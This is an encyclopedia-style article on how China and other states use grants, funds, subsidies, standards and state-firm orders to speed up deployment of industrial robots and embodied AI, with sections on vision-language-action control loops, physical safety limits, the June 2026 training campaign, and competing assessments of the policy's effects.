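# State industrial robotics policy and the pace of embodied AI deployment

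## Industrial robots, embodied AI and the means by which states promote them

State industrial robotics policy is the use of public money, public purchasing, technical standards and trade rules to put more robots to work in an economy. For most of its history, this policy focused on mechanical arms in factories. Since 2025, governments, above all China's, have extended it to embodied AI, meaning machines whose movements come from a trained model rather than a program an engineer wrote in advance. Researchers disagree about how much these policies affect how quickly such machines reach workplaces, and about whether safety rules and labour markets can adjust in time.

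The typical industrial robot is still a factory arm. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the number in use worldwide to about 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics, the trade association that compiles the standard statistics (IFR, 2026, *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application*).

### The factory arm

Engineers bolt a welding arm to the floor of a car plant, fence it off and program its path. The arm moves to a point, closes the welding gun, holds it closed and moves to the next point. It repeats this path for every car body and, without a sensor, would run the same path even if a body failed to arrive.

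The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three programmable axes, for use in industrial automation. Müller (2025) explains these terms in *World Robotics 2025*. "Automatically controlled" means that the control system follows a task program, the instructions that define the job. "Reprogrammable" means that the robot's motions can change without alterations to the mechanism, and "multipurpose" means that such alterations can adapt it to a different application. A manipulator is a chain of jointed or sliding segments. The definition excludes arms that a person steers with a joystick, and the IFR leaves them out of its industrial count.

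The arm does not have to be fixed in place. If it is mounted on a wheeled base, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the base as a service robot, so one machine appears in two sets of statistics. The industrial robot counts are also the basis for robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, which is the usual measure for comparing countries.

### Embodied AI and humanoids

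An embodied AI system is a physical machine that senses, decides and acts through learned models instead of a fixed program. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe such systems as combining the bodies of classical robots, which have little autonomy, with the autonomy of software agents, and they include self-driving cars. They also concede that the term is partly marketing, used to set recent products apart from traditional robotics.

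The difference lies in the control, not the hardware. The same arm could follow a programmed path in the morning and run a learned model in the afternoon. The difference is also a matter of degree. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), from a study group at the engineering body IEEE, sketches a scale from 0 to 4. A robot at level 0 follows pre-programmed logic with no learning. At level 2, a trained policy plans the task while conventional controllers still produce the movements. At level 4, an integrated policy governs everything and keeps learning as the robot works.

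A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, but the term is hard to define precisely, and the IEEE group gave up trying. Requiring two legs or a head excludes machines that everyone calls humanoid, while accepting any human-like feature includes nearly everything. Because stairs, door handles and tools fit human bodies, a single general-purpose machine of that shape might do many jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace. The IFR describes this vision in its summary of a position paper on humanoids.

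"Humanoid" and "embodied AI" mean different things, though publicity often conflates them. A humanoid can perform a dance that an engineer scripted move by move. MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026), a report from a Berlin institute that studies China, warns that the robots in impressive dancing and kickboxing videos are usually preprogrammed or controlled by a person rather than acting autonomously.

### One control cycle

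The model behind many of the newer machines is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Suppose that a mobile robot with two arms receives the instruction "put the bowl on the plate". One cycle goes like this:

1. The cameras take pictures, and sensors read the current angle of each joint.
2. The pictures, the joint angles and the instruction go into the model. Its larger part is a vision-language model, which engineers first trained on images and text and which turns the inputs into an internal description of the scene.
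3. A smaller part, the action expert, turns that description into movements. In many recent models it starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes into a smooth sequence.
4. The result is an "action chunk", a short run of future movements. In an example from Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, the chunk holds ten.
5. The robot carries out the first five and throws the other five away, because by then a newer chunk has replaced them.
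6. The cameras take new pictures and the cycle starts again, until the bowl is on the plate. *rMuscle* (2026), a paper on making such models run faster, calls this the observe–infer–execute loop.

The model generates the path of the robot's hand instead of following one written in a program. The attraction is that if the plate moves ten centimetres, the model should produce a different path, though that path may be a bad one.

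Large models run too slowly to compute a new output for every small motor command, so they output movements in chunks of several at a time. *FutureRTC* (2026) reports that a robot executing a long chunk is acting on old information and responds poorly to sudden changes, while short chunks tend to make the motion jerky where one meets the next. *When to Switch* (2026) adds that the later movements in a long chunk become unreliable without new observations.

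Let H be the number of movements the robot executes per chunk and L the model's computing time, counted in movements. If the robot waits for the model before each chunk, the average movement is based on a picture that is (H − 1)/2 + L steps old. With five movements per chunk, 50 milliseconds per movement and 100 milliseconds of computing, the delay is four steps, or a fifth of a second. In that time, an object drifting at 10 centimetres a second moves 2 centimetres, enough for the robot to miss a handle.

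Wen and colleagues measured the effect of such delays in simulation. They took three publicly available models that almost never fail at the tasks when nothing moves, and set the targets in motion. The targets were a basket to drop a package into, a plate to set a bowl on, a bowl to pick up and a drawer to open. With the target moving at 10 centimetres a second, a computing delay of 100 milliseconds cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74% on another. Some of the loss came from acting on outdated images, and some from the robot pausing while the model computed. Letting the robot keep moving during the computation recovers part of the loss, but the model then has to run more often.

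Public models also do badly on some tasks in which objects stay still, and Wen and colleagues passed over several benchmarks for this reason when choosing their tasks. One of the three models in their study, π0.5, averages 16.9% on RoboCasa365, a broad set of simulated household tasks. The same model can perform a familiar job almost perfectly, and a demonstration will normally show that kind of job.

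### Teleoperation and simulation

The model has to learn from examples of robots or people performing tasks. Much of this material comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while it records its camera images and joint movements. Engineers then train the model to produce similar movements from similar images. *OpenHLM* (2026), a study of humanoids that walk and handle objects, calls teleoperation a foundational data source and points out that the control interface limits what the model can learn, since a rig that controls the whole body at once teaches things that separate controls for arms and legs cannot.

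Collecting training data by teleoperation takes a robot, an operator and many hours. In *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to do part of the training without a robot. They recorded 500 hours of people moving about and handling objects, and combined this with internet video and a smaller amount of data from the robot itself.

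Simulation is the other substitute for data from real robots. A simulated robot can practise around the clock without breaking anything, but real friction, lighting and soft materials differ from their simulated versions, so a model that works in simulation may fail outside it. Researchers call this the reality gap, and Perlo and colleagues list it among the sources of accidental harm. Robot movement has no equivalent of the internet's text, and MERICS notes that companies find it hard to share the data they have because their robots and software differ so much. Governments are interested in data because of these limits.

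### Why fences and emergency stops do not carry over

Factory safety has long relied on two methods. The first is separation, which means keeping people outside a fence and stopping the machine if somebody comes in. The second is limiting the machine's force. A collaborative robot, built to work near people, moves with so little force that a collision is unlikely to injure anyone. The summary of the current industrial robot standard in iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements* includes modern versions of both methods, among them "speed and separation monitoring", which ties the robot's speed to its distance from people, and "power and force limiting".

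Both work best when the engineer knows what the machine will do. A tester can run a welding arm through its whole path and record every point it reaches. A learned model has no finite path, because its output depends on what its cameras see. Prather and Keller's group found the same problem with balance: when the combination of task, robot, surroundings and inputs is new, the range of cases becomes so broad that testing them is barely practical. If the model keeps learning after the sale, or the maker releases a new version, the earlier tests may no longer describe the machine in use.

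Warehouse robots already share space with workers, but they do so by keeping their distance. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, explained at a 2025 trade show that this approach does not suit humanoids, because their value lies in touching things (Tech Briefs, *Safety in Motion*, 2025). Limiting a robot's force helps more, but it does little to protect people from a hot pan or a blade in the robot's hand.

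The emergency stop fails for a simpler reason, which is that a walking robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. A fixed arm, by contrast, is normally safe once its power is cut and its brakes are locked. ISO is drafting a safety standard for walking robots in industrial workplaces, and uses the phrase "actively controlled stability" for a robot that could become unstable without power. The average humanoid in the IEEE group's survey is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, and it may fall on the person who pressed the stop button.

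The group suggests a five-level scale for emergency behaviour. At level 0 the power simply goes off, and at level 1 brakes absorb the motion. At level 2 the robot curls up to make itself smaller. At level 3 it looks around, plans, and moves to a safe position, possibly on reserve power. At level 4 the robot always holds itself so that if it collapsed, it would land away from people. Level 3 needs working sensors and software, but a fault in either may be the reason somebody pressed the button.

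A humanoid can still work safely behind a fence, like any other machine, and Agility showed its own robot in a confined area at that same event. But a buyer who has to build a fence loses much of the reason for choosing a humanoid. A robot on a wide wheeled base avoids the falling problem but still has the others.

### The levers

A state that wants more robots at work has roughly seven means of getting them:

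- Research grants pay universities and firms to work on problems that no product yet solves. They can bring forward the date at which a robot is good enough to buy, usually with a long delay.
- Government guidance funds are state investment funds meant to draw private money into favoured industries. They increase the number of robot makers and let them sell at a loss for longer.
- Purchase subsidies cover part of the buyer's cost and so shorten the payback period. If a robot costs $60,000 and saves $20,000 a year, it pays for itself in three years; with a 30% subsidy it takes about two.
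- Orders to state-owned firms make companies under government control buy or try robots. They create early customers for machines that a private buyer would turn down, and give makers real workplaces to learn in.
- Shared training data comes from training grounds, state-backed sites where operators and robots repeat tasks to produce recordings. It spares each company the cost of collecting everything itself, so far as data from one robot is of use to another.
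- Standards fix common parts, interfaces, tests and safety requirements. They can speed up sales by giving makers a clear target for conformity assessment (the check, by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets safety requirements before sale), or slow them down if the requirements are hard to meet.
- Trade barriers keep foreign robots or components out, or domestic technology in. They shelter local makers and raise costs for local users, so the effect on pace could go either way. The restrictions on importing and selling foreign-made robots that the United States announced in July 2026, which the IFR (2026) is monitoring, are of this kind.

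Most of these policies target robot makers. Purchase subsidies and orders to state-owned firms reach the user, but they take effect when the robot is sold, so a buyer can collect a subsidy and leave the robot unused.

### What counts as deployment

Deployment means a robot doing regular work at a user's site. Making a robot, shipping it or showing it on a stage does not count. A fair test is whether the user would need another way to get the job done if the robot broke down.

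By that test, much activity does not count as deployed embodied AI. A robot that folds shirts all day at a training ground is excluded, because it is there to produce data and no one needs the shirts. So is a three-month trial with the maker's engineers standing by. A robot that a distant operator steers through a full shift every day is deployed, but it is not deployed embodied AI, because a person is making the decisions.

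The available numbers mostly measure deployment only loosely. Even for ordinary industrial robots, the IFR accepts shipments in place of installations, and Müller lists reasons the two can differ: a robot may be in transit, in storage or at the workshop of the firm that will build it into a production line, or a reseller may have exported it without the maker's knowledge. For humanoids the gap is probably wider. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports an estimate from the analyst firm SAG that shipments nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2026 and that more than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses, up from about 50% a year earlier. SAG's founder interprets this as a shift in how people deploy the robots. That may be right, but the figures show where the robots went, not how many were still in use a month later. The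 IFR has set up a dedicated survey of humanoid makers, which began collecting figures for 2025 in February 2026.

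## China's robotics plans from 2015 to 2026

China's government steers its robot industry through a chain of documents. At the top is the five-year plan for the whole economy. Ministries write plans for single industries beneath it, provinces and cities write local versions, and urban districts turn those into grants that a company can apply for. The central documents that matter most for robots are these:

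| Date | Document | Main robot targets |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025 | Robots among ten priority sectors. An expert roadmap added Chinese-brand market shares of 50% by 2020 and 70% by 2025 |
| April 2016 | Robot industry plan for 2016 to 2020 | 100,000 Chinese-brand industrial robots a year and a robot density above 150 by 2020 |
| December 2021 | Robot plan under the 14th Five-Year Plan | Industry revenue growing more than 20% a year, density doubled by 2025 |
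| January 2023 | "Robot+" action plan | Density doubled between 2020 and 2025, 200 model applications in ten fields |
| Late 2023 | Guidance on humanoid robots | Batch production by 2025, large-scale industry by 2027 |
| March 2025 | Government work report | Embodied AI named as a future industry, with no figure |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" action plan | AI devices, agents and applications at 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
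| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Embodied AI among the priority future industries to 2030 |
| June 2026 | Real-world training campaign | More than 100 applications and "10,000-unit-scale" capacity by the end of 2026 |

### Targets for factory robots

Made in China 2025 was the State Council's ten-year programme for upgrading manufacturing. An expert committee set the market-share targets in a separate roadmap, so their official standing was always a little unclear. Local suppliers accounted for 30% of industrial robot installations in 2020, well short of the 50% target, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Their share reached 57% in 2024, 13 percentage points below the target for 2025. Progress varied by industry, and Chinese makers already had 85% of the home market in metal and machinery.

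The plan for 2016 to 2020 had mixed results. China far exceeded its robot density target of 150, reaching 246 in 2020 according to China Justice Observer's *China Unveils Five-Year Plan for Robotics Industry* (2022). The production result is harder to judge because the target of 100,000 robots covered only Chinese brands. Factories in China made 212,000 industrial robots in 2020, but that total includes the Chinese plants of foreign makers. Users in China installed roughly 170,000 robots that year. At a 30% share, Chinese brands would have supplied about 50,000 of those, so unless exports were very large, they reached only around half of the target.

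Fifteen government departments jointly issued the next robot plan in December 2021. Its text, from 工业和信息化部, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), targeted revenue growth above 20% a year. The industry's revenue was just over 100 billion yuan in 2020, and five years of 20% growth would bring it to about 250 billion. Xin Guobin, a vice-minister at MIIT, said in an August 2026 speech, which Webull (2026) relays from state television, that revenue in 2025 was above 300 billion. China therefore seems to have met the target comfortably, although Xin's figure covers only companies above a certain size and the 2020 figure may have a different scope. Revenue also measures robot makers' sales, including exports, so it is a poor guide to how many robots Chinese factories use.

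The best-known target in the 2021 plan was to double robot density by 2025. MIIT's own explanation of the plan, which the electronics industry newspaper 中国电子报 (2021) printed in the month of the plan's release, lists the doubling among the goals for that year. The "Robot+" plan of January 2023 gives the same deadline and names 2020 as the baseline. MERICS's report on embodied AI instead dates the goal to 2030. Density in 2020 was 246, so the target was 492. The International Federation of Robotics counted 470 for 2023, which put China on course to meet the target, though the result depends heavily on the number of manufacturing workers used in the calculation.

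"Robot+" focused on the users of robots, unlike the earlier plans. Seventeen departments signed it because its ten fields of application ranged from factories and farms to hospitals, schools and elderly care, and each field has its own ministry. Local governments then collected examples. Guangdong, the southern province that includes Shenzhen, invited companies to submit theirs in 广东省人工智能与机器人产业创新发展工作领导小组办公室's *关于征集“机器人＋”典型应用场景的通知* (2025), a call for "typical application scenarios". The province added forestry to the ten national fields and made participation voluntary. A target of 200 model applications is easier to meet than a density target, since officials decide which applications count as models.

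### Humanoids enter the plans

In late 2023, MIIT (工业和信息化部) issued *人形机器人创新发展指导意见*, a set of guiding opinions specifically on developing humanoid robots. The ministry expected these robots to be the next disruptive product after computers, smartphones and new-energy vehicles. It divided the technical work into a "brain" (large AI models that perceive and plan), a "cerebellum" (software that controls movement) and the limbs. The intended uses included assembly in electronics and car plants, rescue work, housework, medical care and guarding sensitive sites.

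China aimed by 2025 to have humanoids of an internationally advanced standard in batch production, demonstration projects in several kinds of work, a secure supply of core parts, and two or three companies with global influence. It has met the production goal on any reasonable reading. Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) reports that the country shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, about 80% of the world total. *两部门启动实景实训行动 人形机器人产业规模化应用加速落地* (2026), in the state newspaper 经济参考报, gives a higher figure of about 17,000 from more than 140 makers. But the guidance set no quantity, so a few hundred might have been enough. Its goals for 2027 are even less specific. The industry should be growing to scale, and its products should be "deeply integrated" into the real economy.

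Premier Li Qiang's March 2025 government work report was the first to mention embodied AI, listing it as a future industry alongside quantum technology, biomanufacturing and 6G. The report is the government's annual statement of priorities to the legislature. A mention in it does not come with a budget, but a ministry or a mayor can cite it when proposing to spend money.

The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 has more ambitious figures, but they are harder to interpret. The 70% penetration figure could refer to companies, households or devices, and it covers software agents as well as machines, so it can't be converted into a number of robots. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, reads the percentages as signals to party officials and companies about where the central government wants them to direct their effort. She points to sectoral and provincial documents for the detailed roadmaps,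 and notes that many of the participating local governments are short of cash.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, raised embodied AI's rank again, making it one of six top-priority future industries, according to China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*. Takayuki Ito, president of the International Federation of Robotics, says that thousands of sectoral and regional plans must now align with the national plan. The federation interprets the plan as placing the commercialisation of humanoids close to 2030, and considers their current use in real production limited to demonstrators and pilot projects. Three months after the plan's adoption, two government agencies chose a much earlier date.

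### The June 2026 campaign

On 9 June 2026 MIIT and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which supervises companies owned by the central government, launched a "real-world training" campaign for humanoids and embodied AI. The ministry's news account, 工信微报, published the full notice as *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026). By the end of 2026, humanoids and similar products are to be in regular operation in a number of representative settings, with more than 100 "high-value" applications developed.

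The notice is addressed to the industry departments of Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Hubei, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan, and to unnamed "relevant" central state-owned companies. Each province or city must select at least 20 workplaces across at least two of three areas: industry, services, and specialised work such as emergency response. Each participating central company must select at least ten. Other provinces and companies may join. In February, central state companies had already formed an alliance with private firms, universities and research institutes under SASAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026).

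The timetable is short, with work plans due on 30 June, three weeks after publication, and reports on results due on 30 November. Shao Hao, who runs the phone maker Vivo's robotics laboratory, said six months is not long but a concentrated push could help the industry settle on workable designs sooner (Tian, 2026, *From dance to factory floor*).

The ministries attached a reporting form with a worked example, which is available as 北京市人民政府's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*. In the example, workers at a battery factory plug test connectors into finished battery packs. The connectors carry several hundred volts and can arc, and the factory makes so many variants in small batches that conventional automation is difficult. For this job, the campaign would work as follows:

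1. The factory offers the workstation as a training space and adapts it as little as possible.
2. It forms a consortium with a robot maker, and usually with suppliers of models and parts and a research institute. The members agree on technical targets, on who owns the resulting intellectual property and on how to share the gains.
3. The robot practises on the real line. The factory supplies data on the process, and the maker improves the model and the hardware.
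4. The factory, or an outside body it appoints, tests the robot's success rate, speed, safety and cost, and writes a report.
5. If the robot passes, the province or the parent company promotes its regular use there and at similar sites. MIIT's slogan for this is "validate one, deploy a batch, bring along a whole field".

The example also requires the robot to identify connectors correctly at least 98% of the time, place them to within half a millimetre, finish each plugging operation within 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. These are demanding requirements for a learned model, but people would still have to correct the remaining failures. A robot that plugs a connector every 15 seconds makes 240 attempts an hour, so at 99% success the ten robots in the example would produce about 24 failures an hour.

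Step 4 is the weak point in the design because the factory that leads the consortium may also write the test, set the pass mark and certify the result. The factory has a commercial reason to be strict, since it will have to use the robot. But if it is a state-owned company whose parent has promised SASAC ten successful sites, it also has a reason to be lenient.

The selection rules also favour easy jobs. Workplaces must have a clear need, well-understood conditions, a high degree of standardisation and a plausible economic case. These criteria are sensible if the aim is to have robots working by December, but ordinary industrial arms compete best in highly standardised work. The promise of embodied AI as a general-purpose technology lies in less standardised jobs, which the rules exclude.

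In a question-and-answer text published in 中国电子报 as *实景实训推动人形机器人从“能用”跨越到“好用”* (2026), MIIT explained the need for the campaign by listing shortcomings in models, robot bodies, their fit to particular jobs and the supply of data from real machines. It wanted the industry to move from "kung fu mode" to "work mode".

### Ten thousand robots, or the capacity for them

Press reports describe the campaign's largest number differently. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) described a goal of more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by the end of the year. Tang's *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence* (2026), in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, reported a push for the "commercial rollout of 10,000 humanoid robots".

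The notice's wording is weaker. The campaign is to "带动形成万台级规模落地能力", or roughly, to help create the capability to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand units. China Policy's translation, "ten-thousand-unit-scale deployment capacity", is accurate because 能力 means ability or capacity. The phrase also does not specify humanoids, and the clause before it concerns embodied AI in general. Under this wording, officials could reasonably declare the goal met if 3,000 robots were at work in December and makers and users were plausibly ready for the rest.

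Some people close to the ministry nonetheless treat the figure as a quantity to deliver. Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under MIIT, spoke to 经济参考报 of a 10,000-unit deployment "task" that would quickly bring in orders. The reporting form also has a column for the number of robots each site plans to deploy by November 2026, so the two agencies can calculate a total however the figure in the notice is interpreted. That total will cover more than humanoids, because the form has boxes for humanoids on legs or wheels, four-legged robots, and machines that merely resemble one of these types.

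The quotas give a rough sense of how ambitious a target of 10,000 robots would be. Ten provinces and cities with 20 workplaces each would supply 200 workplaces, which would take 2,000 robots at ten per workplace, as in the battery example. To place the other 8,000 at the same rate, 80 central companies would each have to find ten workplaces. There are about a hundred such companies, so this is possible in theory, but only if nearly all of them took part and nearly all the trials succeeded. The target of 100 applications is much easier to meet, because the provincial quotas alone produce 200 candidates and half of them could fail.

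China shipped more than 10,000 humanoids in 2025, before the campaign began. It therefore already had enough robots, and the campaign is better understood as a search for jobs they can do. Results were not due at the ministries until 30 November, and the goal runs to the end of December, so it is too early to judge the outcome.

The central government offers little money of its own for this work, and the notice encourages provinces to pay for it through special funds and awards. Regions and companies that do well will get preference in later policies, standards and projects, but the notice specifies no penalty for those that fall short.

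### From national goal to local grant in Shanghai

Shanghai's plan for embodied AI, published on 6 August 2025, is an example of how these goals reach companies. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai maps out plan for embodied AI* (2025) summarises it. By 2027 the city aims to have 100 leading companies, 100 application scenarios, 100 competitive products and an industry with output above 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion. The three targets of 100 are probably not based on a forecast of demand.

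Six months later Minhang, one of the city's districts, issued measures to carry out the plan (上海市闵行区经济委员会, *闵行区推进具身智能产业创新发展的若干政策措施*, 2026). A company that develops a core component such as a joint, a sensor or a chip can recover up to 30% of its project spending, with a ceiling of 30 million yuan, once it owns the intellectual property and has the product on sale. The district also covers up to 30% of the cost of computing power, with a ceiling of 5 million yuan a year. It supports a company's purchase of an embodied AI product from an unrelated maker if the company develops the product further and puts it to use.

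A firm in Minhang that spends 40 million yuan on a new robot joint could receive up to 12 million back. A firm that spends 200 million would reach the 30 million ceiling and recover only 15%, so the scheme can cover the largest share of spending on projects below 100 million.

In Shanghai, the June 2026 campaign took the form of fairly ordinary project proposals. *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训申报书模版*, the application template from the city's economic commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会), requires applicants to describe the existing work process, explain what a humanoid or four-legged robot would add, divide the tasks among the partners, give the total investment and its sources, and state the expected results in figures.

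Agibot, a humanoid maker based in Shanghai, built its 15,000th humanoid in June 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). In the same month, eight of its robots worked around the clock for six days on a tablet computer line in Nanchang, loading, unloading and moving parts. The city called this both a deployment and a "prototype validation", and the second term better describes a trial of less than a week. Yao Maoqing, an Agibot executive, told 经济参考报 that the company would increase deployment of the model to 100 units in the third quarter. That is less than 1% of the humanoids Agibot has built, although the company also makes other models for other uses.

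Targets can also be more ambitious at lower levels of government. 北京市科学技术委员会's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, the capital's embodied AI plan, calls for at least 50 core companies citywide by 2027, along with 50 products, 100 large-scale applications and total production above 10,000 robots. Shijingshan, a district in western Beijing, had already proposed to gather more than 50 key companies by the end of 2025 in 石景山区人民政府's draft *石景山区人形机器人产业发展行动计划（2024—2025年）（征求意见稿）*. The draft cited MIIT's humanoid guidance as one of its reasons and aimed for a billion yuan in revenue. The two plans may define companies differently, but a district target as large as the city's suggests that local officials respond to central guidance by setting ambitious targets. Shijingshan later provided a site and funding for a training centre with over 100 humanoids, according to Shijingshan District Government's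 *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan* (2025).

### What the subsidies come to

In March 2025 Zheng Shanjie, the head of the state planning commission, announced a national venture capital guidance fund that should draw in nearly one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over 20 years, the largest sum in Chinese robot policy. The total includes the local government and private money that the fund is meant to attract, so it is not a central budget. Spread evenly, it comes to about 50 billion yuan a year for robotics, quantum technology, hydrogen energy and the rest of AI. Like other guidance funds, it supports companies that make robots rather than those that buy them.

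The city of Beijing offers awards for the first use of new robots, and its economy bureau (北京市经济和信息化局) explains the rules in *机器人创新产品首试首用奖励申报说明*. The maker of a robot still at the engineering prototype stage can claim its production and trial costs, up to 500,000 yuan, when a customer in China uses it for the first time. For a complete system that combines at least two kinds of robot, the limit is 1 million yuan, and no company can receive more than 2 million yuan in a year. Applicants need a test report from an outside laboratory. The user cannot be a trading company, and neither side may own more than 20% of the other. These conditions seem intended to stop companies from collecting awards by selling robots to themselves or to a middleman. They do not require the customer to keep the robot after the trial.

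Jiangsu, the province north of Shanghai, subsidises consumers. Buyers get 15% of the price back, up to 1,500 yuan, so the full rate applies only to products costing 10,000 yuan or less. On a humanoid priced at 100,000 yuan, the subsidy is 1.5%. The subsidy may help sell household cleaning robots and small companion robots, but it is unlikely to determine whether anyone buys a robot for work.

The June campaign relies more on leasing to influence that decision. Its notice encourages "humanoid robots as a service", in which the user rents the machine or pays according to its results. MIIT had proposed "robots as a service" in its 2023 guidance. This could matter more than a modest discount, because a factory that pays only for completed work loses little if the robot is slow or unreliable. The maker or leasing company bears that loss instead, and many makers depend on investors' money.

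## Four views of what state promotion does

Analysts mostly agree on what the Chinese state is doing for robots but disagree about the consequences. Four views account for most of the disagreement. They are partly compatible, and MERICS, a Berlin institute, gives reasons both to doubt the robots and to worry about them.

### Promotion outruns oversight

Shaoshan Liu, who directs embodied AI research at a robotics institute in Shenzhen, argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) that the core risk is governance lag rather than job losses. Governance lag is the gap between the speed at which embodied AI spreads and the slower pace at which public bodies can observe its effects, interpret them and respond. Liu does not claim that this gap will always do more direct harm than lost jobs. He argues that it makes lost jobs, concentrated market power and safety problems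 worse because it determines whether anyone notices them early enough to limit them.

Liu acknowledges that the general idea is old. Legal scholars call it the pacing problem. In 1980 David Collingridge described a related dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its consequences and hardest to steer once they are plain. Liu gives three reasons why embodied AI should make the problem worse than earlier automation did:

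1. Improvements could spread faster. Engineers used to build an automated line for one job, so an improvement mostly stayed in that plant. If many robots run the same general model, a better version can reach all of them as a software update.
2. The effects are harder to see, because robots take over tasks before they eliminate jobs. In a warehouse, mobile robots may do the carrying while workers go on picking, packing and sorting out exceptions. Employment statistics show that the workers still have jobs, but not that their hours, pace or mix of tasks has changed.
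3. Control moves away from the places that feel the consequences. The supplier of a model or platform may decide what a robot can do and how hard it is to switch to a competitor, while injuries and lost hours occur at the sites of other companies. An authority that examines one firm or one product at a time may miss the connection.

From this he derives three delays. Observational lag is the time before deployment and its effects on tasks become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time between a verified signal and a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time between a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment and the arrival of support for the people affected. He counts an enforceable obligation, a formal review or a funded programme as a response, but not a public statement or a preliminary consultation. He would also measure coverage, because a government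 could react quickly to the few deployments it sees and miss the rest.

Liu proposes four remedies. Large users, integrators and platform operators in exposed sectors would report regularly on their robots and workers. Legal obligations would extend up the supply chain, in proportion to what each company controls. Preset thresholds would trigger reviews, worker notification and retraining. Adjustment funds, financed by employers or by charges linked to deployment, would pay for wage insurance and similar support.

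In Liu's example of a threshold, a warehouse operator's robot hours rise by more than 20% in a year while worker hours in the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. Suppose robot hours rise 30%, from 50,000 to 65,000, and the time people spend moving goods falls 15%, from 40,000 hours to 34,000. A review would begin even if the operator had moved the affected workers to packing and dismissed nobody. Liu describes the 20% and 10% thresholds as illustrative and has no data to validate them. He cites late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany as cases of economic upheaval meeting weak institutions, but warns against treating them as predictions.

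The argument is weakest on the speed of deployment. Liu admits that direct data on embodied systems running general models "remain thin". Most of these systems are still in research, pilots or early commercial use, and he accepts that capital costs, safety certification and the work needed at each site could hold them back. The large figures in his paper are for conventional industrial robots, which he treats as a leading indicator.

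He answers that the lack of data is itself a reason to start collecting it. That is a good argument for reporting, which would be useful whether robots spread quickly or slowly. It is a weaker argument for adjustment funds and new duties for suppliers, which are worth their cost only if the effects occur, although the thresholds would postpone some of that cost.

People who doubt the robots reply that a gap cannot widen while deployment is slow. Chinese officials could also say that they observe deployment, since the reporting form for the June 2026 campaign records how many robots each site plans to use. But a count of planned robots at selected sites provides much less information than the data on tasks, hours and wages that Liu wants.

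### Machines and publicity, but little autonomy

Unitree, the humanoid maker from Hangzhou, listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2026. In *Is China's humanoid robot industry a bubble?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, Kynge (2026) wrote that the listing had raised fears that Beijing's ambitions for robots exceed demand. He expects those fears to last until humanoids reach their "ChatGPT moment". According to a summary with the same title from Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, that is when a robot can enter an unfamiliar place and complete about 80% of tasks after simple spoken or written instructions.

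In a speech that month, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said this would take two to three years at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest (Fortune, 2026). His company's shares had just risen 460%, so he had good reason to sound more optimistic.

Sceptics point first to the machines' limited abilities. MERICS quotes the founder of UBTech, another leading maker, as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". Most are in small trials at single sites, usually doing auxiliary tasks. In *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector*, Jeffrey Ding (2026), who translates Chinese writing on AI, relays harsher observations from the business publication LatePost. They include a robot at a company valued at more than 20 billion yuan that spent 15 minutes folding a towel and did not finish, and another that took 70 seconds to move a bearing from a tray to a nearby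 bin.

The next premise is that much of the demand comes from the state or from the robotics industry itself. LatePost describes an arrangement in which a local state-owned company buys a stake in a robot maker, sets up a joint venture with it to collect training data, and buys its robots for the new site. One robot company's prospectus listed government or state-affiliated bodies as four of its five largest customers. Operators of the data-collection sites hope to recover part of their costs by selling recordings back to robot makers, but visitors have found idle robots and unsold data. Unitree's sales also fit this premise, with research and education accounting for 74% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 and industry for 9%, according to KrASIA's *China's Unitree says "GPT moment" for robots remains years away*.

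Price is another obstacle. MERICS cites a calculation by Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker, that a humanoid becomes commercially viable at 160,000 yuan. That equals two years of a worker's cost at 80,000 yuan a year. The average Chinese industrial humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The calculation assumes that the robot replaces one worker. If it does half a worker's job, the break-even price drops to 80,000 yuan, unless the robot works two shifts.

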